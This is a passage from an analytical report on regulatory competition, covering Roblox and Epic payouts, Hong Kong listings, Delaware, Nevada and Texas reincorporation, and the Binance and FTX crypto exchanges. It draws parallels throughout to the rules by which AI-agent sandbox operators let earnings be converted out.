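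Both companies loosened their terms, but it is less clear that either was responding to the other. Roblox's first increase came before Epic published its offer. The higher rate came later and brought Roblox close to Epic's normal terms for spending by some players, which is consistent with a response to Epic. But Roblox restricted that rate to spending by adults, and it may have just wanted more games for an older audience. No public statement appears to link either company's change to its rival's.

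There also seems to be no public count of creators who switched. Roblox and Fortnite use different programming languages and tools, so a studio has to rebuild a Roblox game to bring it to Fortnite, and a large studio may decide to work on both platforms. If Epic's introductory rate ends as first announced, creators' pay per sale will halve, and their reaction should show how much they care about payout terms more clearly than their response to either increase has.

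There is also no clear evidence that the higher cash-out rates caused harm. The lawsuits over child safety at Roblox concern how adults contact children on the platform, and nobody has shown that the rates made this problem worse. Roblox changed only the rates and kept its other controls.

### Hong Kong and Alibaba

Stock exchanges compete for companies that want to sell shares to the public, and their listing rules determine what rights the buyers get. In 2013 the Chinese internet company Alibaba wanted to list in Hong Kong while letting a group of partners, mostly its own managers, nominate most of the board. Hong Kong's rules gave shareholders votes in proportion to their shares, and the city's authorities refused to make an exception. Alibaba listed in New York in September 2014 and raised $25 billion, the largest initial public offering in the world at the time.

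The Hong Kong exchange, a company that earns fees from listings and trading, consulted on allowing dual-class shares, which carry unequal voting rights and let founders keep control after selling most of a company. The city's securities regulator opposed the plan in 2015, and the exchange dropped it. The exchange tried again in 2017, arguing that Hong Kong was missing out on technology companies, and the regulator agreed. The new rules took effect in April 2018. Singapore, which competes with Hong Kong for listings, allowed dual-class shares two months later.

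Companies soon listed in Hong Kong under the new rules, including the phone maker Xiaomi in July 2018 and the delivery company Meituan that September. Alibaba added a Hong Kong listing in November 2019 and raised more than $11 billion. Of the cases here, this is the best evidence of a platform losing a participant over a rule, loosening the rule because of competition and then gaining business.

The loosening still took almost four years after Alibaba listed in New York, largely because the exchange needed approval from a regulator that did not earn its income from listings. Hong Kong also limited the new rules to large, innovative companies and capped founders' shares at ten votes each.

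Evidence of harm is weaker. Critics of dual-class shares worry that managers who cannot be outvoted will serve themselves at other shareholders' expense. A year after listing, Xiaomi's shares were more than 40% below their offer price, but that alone doesn't show that its voting structure was to blame, since many other things affect a phone maker's share price. Investors could also see the voting terms before they bought and pay less for the shares, while victims of spillover harm would not have that choice.

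### The Texas Stock Exchange

In a newer contest between stock exchanges, companies have moved without an obvious loosening of rules. According to KTRH's *Will Ya'll Street Remain Competitive After Democratic Gov. Gina Hinojosa Takes Over?* (2026), nearly a dozen public companies have moved to the Texas Stock Exchange in Dallas since it began trading in July 2026. The department store chain Dillard's and the pipeline company Energy Transfer moved their primary listings from the New York Stock Exchange, while Texas Capital Bancshares and IBC Bank came from Nasdaq.

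Few companies have made such a move, even though it is fairly easy. American shares can trade on many exchanges wherever the company has its primary listing, so a company that leaves New York keeps its access to investors there, just as an agent with portable credentials could keep its customers.

The financial commentator Derrick Kinney told KTRH that low taxes, low costs and light state regulation make the exchange attractive, especially to companies based in Texas. Energy Transfer and both banks have their headquarters there. But a Texas company can have those advantages while listing its shares in New York, so they don't explain why it would change exchanges. Local loyalty, lower fees or more attention from a small exchange might explain it. KTRH reports no difference in listing rules that would count as venue shopping, and after five months it would be too early to see any harm to investors.

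To prepare for competition from a new rival in Dallas, the New York Stock Exchange moved its small Chicago exchange there in 2025 and renamed it NYSE Texas. It offered companies a second listing on that exchange, which let them associate themselves with Texas without leaving New York.

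## Choosing lenient rules without moving: American company law

An American company chooses the state where it incorporates separately from the exchange that lists its shares. A firm with all its staff in Ohio and its shares listed in New York can incorporate in Delaware, Nevada or Texas, and can later switch states without relocating. This is one of the closest parallels among older kinds of venue shopping to copying an AI agent from one sandbox to another. Scholars have argued about the effects of this freedom for half a century, and the companies that have left Delaware since 2024 have given them new evidence.

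### How a company picks its law

American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, wherever the company does business. Internal affairs are the relations among directors, managers and shareholders, including what duties a director owes and when a shareholder may sue. The rule covers only internal affairs, so a Nevada corporation that pollutes a river in Ohio is still subject to Ohio and federal law.

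An existing company can change its state of incorporation with no major consequence except the change of law, as Kahan (2023) explains in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*. Egan (2026) describes two usual routes in *The Rise of 'DEXIT'*. The company can file papers that convert it into an entity of the new state, without transferring assets, or it can merge into a new company formed there.

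Managers usually start the move. The board has to recommend it, and then holders of a majority of the voting shares have to approve it. Managers who dominate the board can therefore block a move that would help shareholders. To make a move that would hurt shareholders, they need other shareholders' votes unless they own enough shares themselves, whereas a deployer can move an agent without anyone's vote.

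Delaware relies partly on this business for state revenue. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics* counts 2,287,728 legal entities at the end of 2025, including 425,765 corporations. More than two thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, are among these entities. The Division collected about $2.05 billion in taxes and fees in fiscal year 2025. Much of that was franchise tax, an annual charge for keeping a legal home in the state. Spotlight Delaware (2026) puts the income at about a third of all state revenue.

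The largest corporations pay Delaware at most $250,000 a year, so losing the very biggest costs the state no more than losing any other company at the cap. A sandbox operator that takes 5% of every payment loses more when the departing deployer earns more. If one deployer's agents earned $10 million a month, losing them would cost the operator $500,000 a month, so it would have much more reason than Delaware to give its biggest customers what they want.

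### The Delaware effect and the California effect

The political scientist David Vogel used the term "Delaware effect" for jurisdictions loosening their rules to attract business. He contrasted it with a "California effect", in which strict rules spread. California set tighter limits on car emissions than the rest of the country. Carmakers met the limits to sell cars there, and other states later adopted the same standards.

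The two effects depend on what brings a company under a rule. A company can escape a state's company law by registering in another state. But a carmaker that sells in a state must meet its emissions limit wherever the carmaker is registered, so it can escape the limit only by giving up its customers there. An operator's conversion rule works like company law, while a destination rule, applied where the money arrives, would work like the emissions limit.

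Finance researchers use "Delaware effect" differently, to mean the extra value that investors seem to place on companies incorporated in Delaware. "Delaware premium" is a clearer name for this extra value.

### Cary's race and the investors' reply

In 1974 William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the federal securities regulator, accused Delaware of leading a race to the bottom. Managers choose where to incorporate, so a state that wants their fees will write laws that suit managers at shareholders' expense. According to a paper by Verstein, Cary quoted a declaration that a favourable climate for corporations was Delaware's public policy, and he attributed the policy to the state's need for revenue.

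Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that if a state's law let managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, investors would pay less for the shares. The company would then have more trouble raising money and would be easier for a rival to buy. Roberta Romano of Yale supported this view in 1985 with evidence that share prices tended to do better than expected when companies moved to Delaware.

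An invented example shows where each side has the stronger argument. A company is worth $100 million under a strict law. A lax law would let its founder, who also runs it, take an extra $4 million in pay and perks, but the shares would lose $5 million in value because another $1 million would be wasted.

Suppose the founder owns the whole company and is about to sell 60% of it. If buyers understand the law, choosing the lax state costs the founder $5 million: $3 million through a lower sale price and $2 million on the shares kept. That exceeds the $4 million the founder would gain, so the founder picks the strict state. After the sale, moving to the lax state would still bring in $4 million but cost the founder only $2 million. Winter's reply therefore works best for companies about to sell shares, while Cary's fear fits companies that have already sold them. If buyers foresee the later move,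 they will pay less at the start, so the founder would gain by convincingly promising to stay.

Kahan makes the same distinction between the two moments and thinks the camps disagree less than they appear to. Lucian Bebchuk, the best-known recent defender of Cary's view, argues only that firms will accept some loss of value when the benefit to managers is large enough. Prominent scholars on Winter's side concede that managers regularly choose rules that protect them from hostile takeovers but lower the company's value. Kahan also doubts that large investment funds regularly vote for moves that hurt them, because they hold shares in many companies, face the same question repeatedly, and can pay advisers to study it.

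A milder theory is that managers propose the move that suits them best among those that leave shareholders no worse off. Each move then raises the company's value slightly or not at all, and Kahan calls the result a "crawl upwards".

### Share prices and the vanishing premium

Researchers have tested the argument by comparing companies' Tobin's Q, which is the market value of a company's assets divided by their value in its accounts. *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (Daines, 2001) found that Delaware companies were worth significantly more by this measure than companies incorporated elsewhere, after allowing for size, industry, profitability, investment opportunities and managers' shareholdings. Delaware companies were also more likely to receive takeover bids, which suggests that their managers had less protection from being replaced.

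*The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (Subramanian 2004) extended the method and found a premium among small companies from 1991 to 1996 but none afterwards. Larger companies, which made up 98% of the sample by size, showed none in any year from 1991 to 2002. Subramanian's 2002 draft put the early premium at 2–3% and suggested two reasons for its fading. Delaware's courts may have made it as easy for boards to refuse a takeover as it was in other states, or the spread of pay in shares may have given managers everywhere a reason to care about the share price.

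Company founders with special voting shares may face a different trade-off. *Is There a Delaware Effect for Controlled Firms?* (2018), a study described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, covered companies with dual-class shares from 1996 to 2001 and found that those incorporated in Delaware were worth about 4% less than those incorporated elsewhere. Stronger companies with controlling shareholders may have avoided Delaware, or its courts may have handled such companies badly.

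CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (2015) points out a weakness in these comparisons, which record whether a company is incorporated in Delaware but not the content of Delaware law. A premium could come from experienced judges, lawyers who know the rules, or the kind of company that picks the state. Even a well-established premium would not show that competition improves the law, because Delaware's law could be better than other states' and still be worse than a law written without regard to fees.

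### Accounts that needed correcting in Nevada

Nevada is the second most popular state for companies that incorporate away from home, and it demands less of directors and managers than Delaware does. In *What Happens in Nevada?*, Barzuza and Smith (2014) found that between 2000 and 2011, Nevada companies were 30–40% more likely than companies elsewhere to report financial results that they later had to correct.

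The gap remained when only serious cases were counted, such as restatements that cut earnings or raised suspicions of fraud, and when each Nevada company was matched with a similar one in Delaware. It came mostly from companies that incorporated in Nevada after the state broadly protected directors and officers from liability.

This result could arise because companies already prone to bad accounting choose Nevada, or because Nevada law makes managers more careless. Barzuza and Smith found support for both explanations. To isolate the effect of the law, they used the location of a company's headquarters, which affects whether it picks Nevada but should not by itself affect its accounts. This test suggested that the law causes riskier accounting, but the result was statistically significant in only some versions of the test. Companies that moved to Nevada from another state also seemed prone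 to restatements before they moved, though few had moved.

If lax conversion rules mainly attract deployers that would have cheated anyway, a sandbox operator that loosens its rules moves more fraud than it creates, and an operator can protect itself by screening newcomers. But screening at entry will not catch ordinary deployers that become careless because the rules are lax.

Nevada's lax company law does not clearly hurt shareholders. Barzuza and Smith found no discernible effect on company value. *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value* (Eldar 2017) finds no convincing evidence that incorporating in Nevada lowers share prices. It cites a study by Kate Litvak that found higher values for companies incorporated there than for those incorporated elsewhere, including Delaware. Some small companies may gain little from strict law and prefer to avoid the cost of lawsuits.

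### Why Delaware had so few rivals

Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, argued that Delaware faced little competition for incorporations because no other state stood to gain meaningful tax revenue or legal business from them. Matching Delaware would also mean building up expert courts and precedent over many years, and state officials cared more about political goals than fee income.

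Delaware's popularity also makes it more attractive. Kahan notes that lawyers and investors know its law best, and that its courts settle more disputes each year, which makes the law even clearer. Spotlight Delaware reports that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, told a meeting of the state's financial forecasting panel that venture capital investors' standard documents still require Delaware law. Agent sandboxes do not yet have comparable case law or standard documents.

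Mark Roe of Harvard argued in *Delaware's Competition* (2003) that Delaware's real competitor is the federal government. Congress can replace any part of state company law, and has done so for subjects such as the conduct of takeover bids. Delaware therefore has to avoid a scandal large enough to provoke Congress into acting, whatever other states do. Magnuson counts the same threat among the forces that keep states' laws similar. A government that could impose a single conversion rule might restrain sandbox operators in this way, but only once the damage was visible enough for legislators to act.

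### Delaware, Texas and Nevada since 2024

In January 2024 a Delaware court struck down a $56 billion pay package for Elon Musk, although Tesla's shareholders had approved it. Musk moved Tesla and other companies to Texas (Texas Tribune, 2026). *DExit* (Jetley and Mulford, 2025) reports that business press coverage of companies changing states more than tripled compared with 2021–2023.

Delaware responded with a law, SB 21, which its governor signed in March 2025. It protects directors, managers and controlling shareholders from successful lawsuits over deals in which they have a personal interest. The protection applies if the deal is approved by an informed committee of disinterested directors, by the disinterested minority shareholders, or in some cases by both (Skadden, 2026). The law also narrows shareholders' right to inspect company records.

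Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended SB 21 for Delaware, says the legislature acted amid concern that companies might relocate, and that supporters stressed the need to protect franchise revenues. Delaware calls the law a balance between managers and investors. *Nevada v. Delaware*, an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes it as a step toward Nevada's approach. The article argues that in Nevada, shareholders must allege intentional wrongdoing before a case can proceed, but cannot get the records that would show it.

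A Clearway Energy shareholder who was suing over a $117 million purchase from the company's controlling shareholder soon challenged SB 21. The new law covered past deals as well as future ones unless a case was already under way by 17 February 2025, according to Mondaq. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 27 February 2026. It ruled that SB 21 neither stripped the state's business court of its constitutional powers nor unlawfully cancelled shareholders' existing claims, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

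Texas created specialised business courts in 2023. In 2025 it codified the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make in good faith. According to JD Supra's *Lone Star Ambitions*, Texas courts are unlikely to apply the tougher tests used in Delaware. Texas companies can also set a minimum shareholding for anyone who wants to sue on the company's behalf or put a proposal to a vote, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DExit* (2026) notes.

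The computer maker Dell had its headquarters in Texas but its legal home in Delaware. Chowdhury (2026) reports in *Dell leaves Delaware, returns home to Texas* that a committee of independent directors recommended moving the legal home to Texas, and shareholders voted on 25 June 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas* that the plan won 97% approval. Michael Dell controls most of the votes, so the outcome was never in much doubt, although most of the other votes probably also favored the move. The oil company ExxonMobil moved its legal home from New Jersey to Texas after a vote in May.

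Investors have been less willing to approve reincorporation where no founder controls the vote, which is roughly what the example of the founder would lead us to expect. *Shareholder Approval Is Not Guaranteed for Texas and Nevada Reincorporations* (Morrison, 2026) reports on five 2026 votes at sizeable, widely held companies. Support averaged 53% of all shares, and two proposals failed. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Lessons from ExxonMobil*, many of the first companies to choose Texas, in 2025, had a controlling shareholder or founder, and they often adopted the full set of limits on lawsuits and proposals.

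Texas may also prove less reliable for companies than it looked. In November 2026, Democrats won all three seats on the appeals court that hears its business cases, replacing Republican appointees. Voters also elected a Democratic governor, who will choose the business court judges in 2028. In his Newsday column *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), Justin Fox recalls Romano's argument that Delaware's dependence on company fees commits it to treating companies well. By Fox's figures, those fees made up 26.6% of Delaware's net revenue in the latest fiscal year, while Texas does not report them separately.

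The same reasoning applies to *q*, the chance that a sandbox operator honours balances. An operator that depends on its sandbox for income has more to lose by breaking its promises than a large company that runs one as a sideline, though the large company may have more money to cover losses.

### How many companies have left

Few companies have left compared with the number that stayed. Glass Lewis' *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends Part 1* (2026) counts 44 American companies that asked shareholders to approve a change in their state of incorporation during the main voting season, up from 28 in 2025 and 17 in 2024. Twenty wanted to leave Delaware and 13 wanted to move there. Sixteen wanted to move to Texas, compared with two the year before.

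Twenty companies are about one in 21,000 of Delaware's corporations. That share understates their importance, because most of the state's corporations are small and private, while the ones leaving are listed on stock exchanges. But even if all 20 left and each had been paying the maximum $250,000, Delaware would lose $5 million a year, about a quarter of one percent of its income from the business.

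| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations in Delaware | 401,760 at the end of 2024 | 425,765 at the end of 2025 |
| New Delaware corporations | 58,313 in 2024 | 74,716 in 2025 |
| Large public companies gained or lost through changes of state | 4 gained, 2022–2023 | 11 lost, 2024 to mid-2025 |
| Share of companies going public | Over 80%, 2022–2024 | Just under 62% in 2025 |
| State revenue from the business | $2,006.5 million in fiscal 2024 | $2,050.4 million in fiscal 2025 |

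The figures for large public companies come from Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026). Those for companies going public come from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey, as reported on TheCorporateCounsel.net in *DExit* (2026). Delaware itself puts its share of newly listed companies in 2025 at nearly 70%. That share has fallen on either count, which could matter more in the long run than the departures.

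The pace looks less unusual over a longer period. Kahan cites counts of 373 public companies that changed states between 1991 and 2001 and 607 between 1995 and 2013. Both average more than 30 a year. The 44 proposals in the 2026 season are not far above that, although the counts use different methods and not all proposals pass.

According to Verstein's *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* (2026), private companies provide about two thirds of Delaware's income from incorporations, and they have been incorporating there faster than before. The state averaged 1,090 new corporations a week in 2020–2024 and 309 more a week than that in 2025. No other state had a statistically significant increase.

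Patibanda-Sanchez partly credits SB 21 with reassuring companies. Verstein is more cautious, because the rise began before the legislature announced the bill in February 2025, and events outside Delaware, such as the change of president, may have caused it.

Delaware loosened its law because it feared an exodus, when it had lost only a handful of large companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What the Past Can Teach Us About SB 21* argues from history that an exodus was less likely than the law's supporters claimed. In the operators' game, how far an operator loosens its rules depends on *b*, the diversion effect. The game assumes the operator knows *b*, but a real operator has to estimate it. If its estimate is too high, it will loosen too far, and it may not learn this from experience, because when deployers stay it can credit the looser rules, though they might have stayed anyway.

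### Two conditions for a regulatory race

In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) reviewed the research on labour law, environmental protection, company law, and banking and finance. They argue that a race requires firms to move across borders because of differences in the costs and benefits of regulation, and governments to write their rules to influence those moves. They conclude that both conditions hold only rarely.

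More often, political pressures inside each place produce a variety of rules, and firms and people choose the ones that suit them. Where rules converge, governments have usually harmonised them on purpose or copied each other. This is consistent with Radaelli's review of European regulation and Magnuson's account of American states.

American company law since 2024 meets the condition about governments fairly well. *The State of US Reincorporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) notes that Delaware, Nevada and Texas each passed laws intended to attract or keep companies. Fee income cannot explain all of this. *The race for corporate America* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Texas cares less about fees than about persuading companies to bring some of their operations there. Nevada charges little, and Sonoma Pharmaceuticals, a Colorado company, told shareholders that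 reincorporating in Nevada would replace about $200,000 a year in Delaware fees with $650. Kahan and Kamar were right that other states had little money to gain, but Texas and Nevada competed for companies anyway.

It is less clear that the condition about firms is met. Not many companies have moved, and their reasons are mixed. Dell and ExxonMobil already had their headquarters in Texas. Sonoma wanted lower fees as well as fewer lawsuits.

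Sandbox operators are probably more willing than most governments to set conversion terms with deployers' movements in mind, because they have no voters and few aims besides income. A company such as OKX, which also runs an exchange, might loosen its terms even when the sandbox itself earns nothing, much as Texas tries to attract companies for the sake of jobs.

Whether deployers will move is less certain. Moving an agent is easier than moving a company because it requires no board recommendation, shareholder vote or new legal advice. But companies could already change states fairly easily, by filing papers and holding a vote, and for most of them the difference in law was not worth the effort. Deployers have a more direct incentive, because a looser conversion rule brings them money every month, while a looser company law helps managers only if someone would otherwise have sued them. The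 present marketplaces don't show whether this incentive is enough, since their conversion terms are nearly the same.

### Shareholders and bystanders

Winter's reply to Cary holds only if the people harmed by a bad law can foresee the harm and pay less for what they buy. Shareholders mostly can, because they know where a company is incorporated when they buy its shares. They also vote on a move to another state's law, and can sell if they dislike the result.

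Shareholders only partly consent to a company's choice of law. A controlling founder can outvote the outside shareholders every time, and SB 21 changed the rules for deals companies had already made. Creditors and employees have no vote. Still, most people affected by the choice had some dealings with the company and some chance to protect themselves.

Someone robbed by a fraudulent agent outside its sandbox may never have heard of the operator. If the $5 million loss in the founder's example fell on strangers, the shares would not lose value, and the founder would choose the lax state both before and after selling them. The investors' reply therefore does not address spillover harm, and evidence that Delaware or Nevada companies hold their value does not measure it.

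Reincorporating in another state does not change the American law that governs a company's harm to strangers. Dell's move to Texas changed the law between Dell and its shareholders, but a customer in Ohio kept every protection that Ohio gives. Swire argued that competition among states over pollution rules would fail badly if the federal government repealed its minimum standards. A sandbox's conversion rule is a private term between operator and deployer, but it also affects how much stolen money can reach the outside world. Company law offers no precedent for letting the people who profit from a venue choose such a rule for everyone else.

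## Moving the firm while its customers stay: crypto exchanges

When a company reincorporates in Texas, the rules change almost only for its managers and shareholders. An operator that moved its sandbox abroad to escape a conversion rule would be trying something bolder, because it would still want to serve deployers in the country it had left. Crypto exchanges have tried this since 2017. An exchange holds customers' money as balances and decides how much each may withdraw, as a sandbox operator would. Some of its customers are trading firms whose software places the orders.

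### Binance without a headquarters

Changpeng Zhao set up the exchange Binance in Hong Kong in 2017. Fortune (2025) reports that China banned crypto trading within weeks and that Zhao then moved the company. By September it was in Japan. Six months later, after a warning from Japanese regulators, it announced a move to Malta, though Protos' *Binance ‘Chutes and Ladders’ ends where it started* questions whether it ever actually moved there. In February 2020 Malta's financial regulator said it had not authorised Binance. Zhao said that year that the Binance office would be wherever he sat.

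The main official account is the *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), which settled a lawsuit by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. Zhao and Binance agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings, but they admitted the facts in their separate guilty pleas.

Zhao owned scores of companies that ran Binance. One Irish holding company owned at least 24 that served customers or held licences in various countries. Another owned at least 43, some of which ran the technology and signed contracts with suppliers. The court found that Binance deliberately used this "maze" to obscure who owned and controlled the exchange and where it was located. Customers probably noticed little when the firm moved, because the trading platform stayed the same.

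### The customers Binance said it had barred

For roughly its first two years, Binance took no steps to keep Americans out. From 2019 it announced a series of restrictions, which the court found superficial.

| When | What Binance announced | What the court found |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | It could not serve "any U.S. person" | About 19.9% of customers were in the US in January 2020, and 17.8% in June 2020 |
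| Mid-2019 | Limits on access from certain countries | Anyone who withdrew less than two bitcoin a day could trade without an identity check |
| September 2019 | It was blocking customers by internet address | A pop-up asked visitors from American addresses to click a button saying they were not American |
| August 2021 | Every user had to prove their identity, and unverified accounts would soon allow withdrawals only | Unverified customers could still deposit and trade after the deadline, and by February 2022 Binance had verified only 30–40% of its customers |

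The two-bitcoin limit combined a cap with an identity check, both of which are also settings in Roblox's conversion rules. Binance set the limit in bitcoin, so it became looser as bitcoin's price rose. Two bitcoin were worth about $20,000 in mid-2019 and more than $100,000 in the spring of 2021.

Binance also made it easy for its best American customers to stay. Staff helped them open "new" accounts with new identity documents, then moved their bonuses, status and withdrawal limits across. This practice was written company policy by October 2020. It cut *S*, the switching cost in the deployer's formula, to almost nothing. Binance published a guide to software that hides a user's location, hinting that readers might want to "unlock sites that are restricted in your country". Meanwhile, Zhao had staff replace the label "U.S." in parts of the customer database with "UNKWN".

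The motive was fees. Binance charged for each trade, and its internal reports showed that Americans trading futures and similar contracts brought in a meaningful part of its billions of dollars in revenue.

### How the authorities reached it

American law applied to Binance because it had American customers, so the authorities did not have to determine where it was headquartered. In November 2023 the company pleaded guilty to breaking US laws on money laundering, money transmission and sanctions, and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. Zhao also pleaded guilty, resigned as chief executive and later served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

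Binance also depended on American financial companies, which it could not take along when it moved its own offices. Courthouse News cites a Reuters investigation alleging that in early 2021 Binance moved $400 million to a trading firm of Zhao's from an account that its American affiliate, Binance.US, held at Silvergate, a Californian bank. In February 2023 New York's financial regulator ordered Paxos, which issued the Binance-branded dollar stablecoin, to stop creating new tokens. About $16 billion of the coin was then in circulation.

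Other countries restricted exchanges' access to their residents. Forkast reported that Binance was closing its Singapore accounts in February 2022 because regulators were not going to approve its licence there. It was also banned or in difficulty with regulators in Hong Kong, Japan, Malaysia, Australia, Italy and the UK. One small country could not have done much by itself to a company of that size, but the list includes several of the markets where an exchange would most want to operate.

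The order covers conduct from July 2019, more than four years before the settlement. In the CFTC's part of the deal, Binance gave up $1.35 billion in fees and paid a penalty of the same amount. A company that expects to hand back its fees and pay an equal penalty if caught still profits on average from ignoring the rule when the chance of being caught is below one half. The full $4.3 billion settlement makes ignoring the rule less attractive, but the delay makes it more attractive, and Binance kept the market position it had built in the meantime.

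Binance has since looked for a headquarters. By December 2025 it had licences in Abu Dhabi, and a spokesperson did not deny Fortune's conclusion that it had apparently chosen the city. Fortune explains that a major financial firm has practical reasons and governance obligations to be based somewhere. Binance had trouble with licensing in the European Union in 2026 but said it had no plans to leave, according to PYMNTS's *Binance Pledges to Remain in EU Following License Troubles* (2026).

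Regulators might find a sandbox operator harder or easier to reach depending on how it pays its deployers. An operator that pays them through banks and issuers of dollar stablecoins relies on the same kinds of company that Binance did. It would rely on those companies less if its deployers spent most of their earnings on computing inside the sandbox.

### FTX and its customers abroad

The authorities stepped in at FTX only after its customers' money was gone. Sam Bankman-Fried ran the exchange from Hong Kong until September 2021, then moved it to the Bahamas, which had recently passed a law for crypto businesses. Hong Kong's long Covid quarantines were another reason for the move. The Bahamas has about 400,000 people, and nearly all of FTX's customers lived somewhere else.

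FTX had secretly let Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's own trading firm, use customers' deposits. When doubts about Alameda spread in early November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX stopped paying within days. The Bahamian regulator froze the assets of FTX's local company on 10 November. FTX filed for bankruptcy in the United States the next day, owing customers about $8 billion that it did not have.

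FTX began misusing deposits before it left Hong Kong, so the move didn't cause the fraud. The Bahamian regulator licensed FTX without uncovering the fraud, and it had less at stake in looking because few of the customers lived in the Bahamas. To customers, the chance that the operator honours balances (*q*) had seemed close to 1 because every earlier withdrawal had gone through.

Customers of FTX's Japanese subsidiary did much better. Japan required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own, and these customers could withdraw again from February 2023. Most others waited another two years for their first payments. The bankruptcy estate recovered enough to repay most customers in full with interest, but their claims were valued at November 2022 prices. A customer who had held one bitcoin had a claim of about $17,000, and by the time payments began in early 2025 a bitcoin cost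 nearly $100,000.

The United States prosecuted Bankman-Fried after the Bahamas extradited him. A New York jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. But the prosecution came after customers had lost money, while the Japanese rule protected customers beforehand. In both cases, a country where customers lived took the action, which suggests that such a country does better to regulate how an operator holds its residents' money than to rely on pursuing the operator later.

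### Whether traders follow lenient rules

Binance and FTX are only two cases. *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets* (Feinstein and Werbach, 2021) tests more broadly whether trading moves when governments announce stricter rules, using regulatory announcements from around the world.

*Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?*, the researchers' 2020 article in The Regulatory Review, describes the working version of their study, which covered 56 exchanges and the two largest cryptocurrencies, bitcoin and ether. The researchers collected dozens of major government actions in six large markets, including China, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. The actions included new licences for exchanges, money-laundering rules, tax decisions, enforcement cases and court rulings. The researchers checked whether trading on exchanges in that country was unusually high or low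 immediately after each action. They also checked worldwide volume and prices.

Hundreds of versions of the analysis showed almost no sign that traders left a country that tightened its rules or moved to one that welcomed them. In some versions, certain kinds of regulatory action were associated with a fall in the worldwide price, but not with a shift in trading volume. Feinstein and Werbach found this surprising because moving is so easy. They argue in *The Dog that Didn't Bark* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) that if even crypto traders stay put, there is also some reason to doubt that less mobile industries will flee regulation.

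The result is encouraging for strict operators, but the evidence is weak. For some of the 23 American actions, the margin of error ranged from trading stopping entirely to trading more than doubling, so the study could have missed an effect large enough to ruin an exchange. Feinstein and Werbach acknowledge that null results support only limited conclusions, which is in tension with their advice that governments should not treat flight as a first-order concern.

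They also measured changes just after an announcement, so they would miss a slow drift over several years. They would also miss customers who were already trading offshore. According to Binance's own reports, almost a fifth of its customers were in the US in early 2020, after it had officially barred US customers. Those customers' trades on Binance would not have counted as American volume before or after a new American rule.

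Businesses seem to have moved more readily than traders. Feinstein and Werbach note that many issuers of new tokens registered outside the US to avoid its securities law, and that exchanges sometimes declined to list tokens for American customers. Outright bans in a few countries also reduced trading there.

By contrast, Auer and Claessens found in *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News* that prices, transaction volumes and numbers of users all react substantially to regulatory news. News of general bans and of treatment under securities law did the most harm, followed by news about money laundering and about restricting links between crypto and regulated markets. They attribute these reactions partly to the crypto market's reliance on regulated institutions, which keeps the market divided along national lines.

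The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because a market can lose value without any trader changing country. In both studies, restrictions on links with regulated markets come closest to a limit on conversion. Auer and Claessens found that these restrictions hurt the market, while Feinstein and Werbach, who included them among their events, detected no move to other countries. For a sandbox operator, that would mean a small diversion effect and perhaps a larger creation effect, though neither study was designed to separate the two.

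### Volume that nobody traded

Exchanges report their own trading volume, and many have made it up. In *Crypto Wash Trading*, Cong, Li and colleagues (2023) studied 29 exchanges from 9 July to 3 November 2019. In a wash trade, the same party is both buyer and seller, so the trade adds to reported volume without anything changing hands.

The tests looked for patterns that real trading leaves and that are hard to fake. In many kinds of real data, more numbers begin with 1 than with 9. People also prefer round amounts, such as 10 coins instead of 9.7316, and very large trades become rarer at a predictable rate as their size increases. Regulated exchanges showed all of these patterns. Higher-ranked unregulated exchanges failed more than 20% of the tests, and lower-ranked ones failed more than 60%.

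Cong and colleagues used round trade sizes to estimate how much volume was fake. Programs that generate fake trades usually pick random sizes, which are rarely round. For example, suppose regulated exchanges have two units of unrounded trading for each unit of rounded trading, and an unregulated exchange reports 10 units rounded and 90 unrounded. Only 20 of the 90 look genuine, and the other 70 are probably fake. By this method, wash trades made up an average of 77.5% of volume on the unregulated exchanges. The method assumes that honest traders round their orders about as often on both kinds of exchange. After Cong and colleagues adjusted for differences between exchanges, the estimate for the twelve lower-ranked unregulated ones, originally above 80%, was still above 70%.

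The exchanges had a reason to fake trading volume because websites ranked them by it and traders prefer busy exchanges, where it is easier to buy and sell. An exchange that faked 70% of its volume moved up about 46 places in the rankings. Newer exchanges with fewer users faked volume more. Some ranking sites have since changed their methods to filter out suspect trades.

Fake trades could badly mislead anyone who judges the demand for lenient rules by market share. If a strict exchange and a lax one each report 100 units of volume, but 77.5 of the lax exchange's units are fake, the lax exchange has about 18% of real trading instead of half. Fake trades also make it harder to track traders who moved. A reported fall in volume on a regulated exchange would be fairly reliable, but fake trades could hide the same traders' arrival on an unregulated one.

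Sandbox operators would have the same temptation. An operator could run its own agents on both sides of a deal and report a thriving market, and deployers might join to reach customers who don't exist. Agent payments already have this problem. Hodge found self-payments and other suspicious flows in the x402 total and removed them. A rival that believed the inflated figures might wrongly conclude that it was losing business and loosen its own conversion rule in response.

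### One licence for the whole European Union

The EU has tried to stop exchanges from choosing lax countries by writing one set of rules for all its members. The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to exchanges and other crypto service providers since 30 December 2024. A foreign exchange that wants to recruit EU customers needs a MiCA licence, although customers may still approach an unlicensed exchange entirely on their own initiative.

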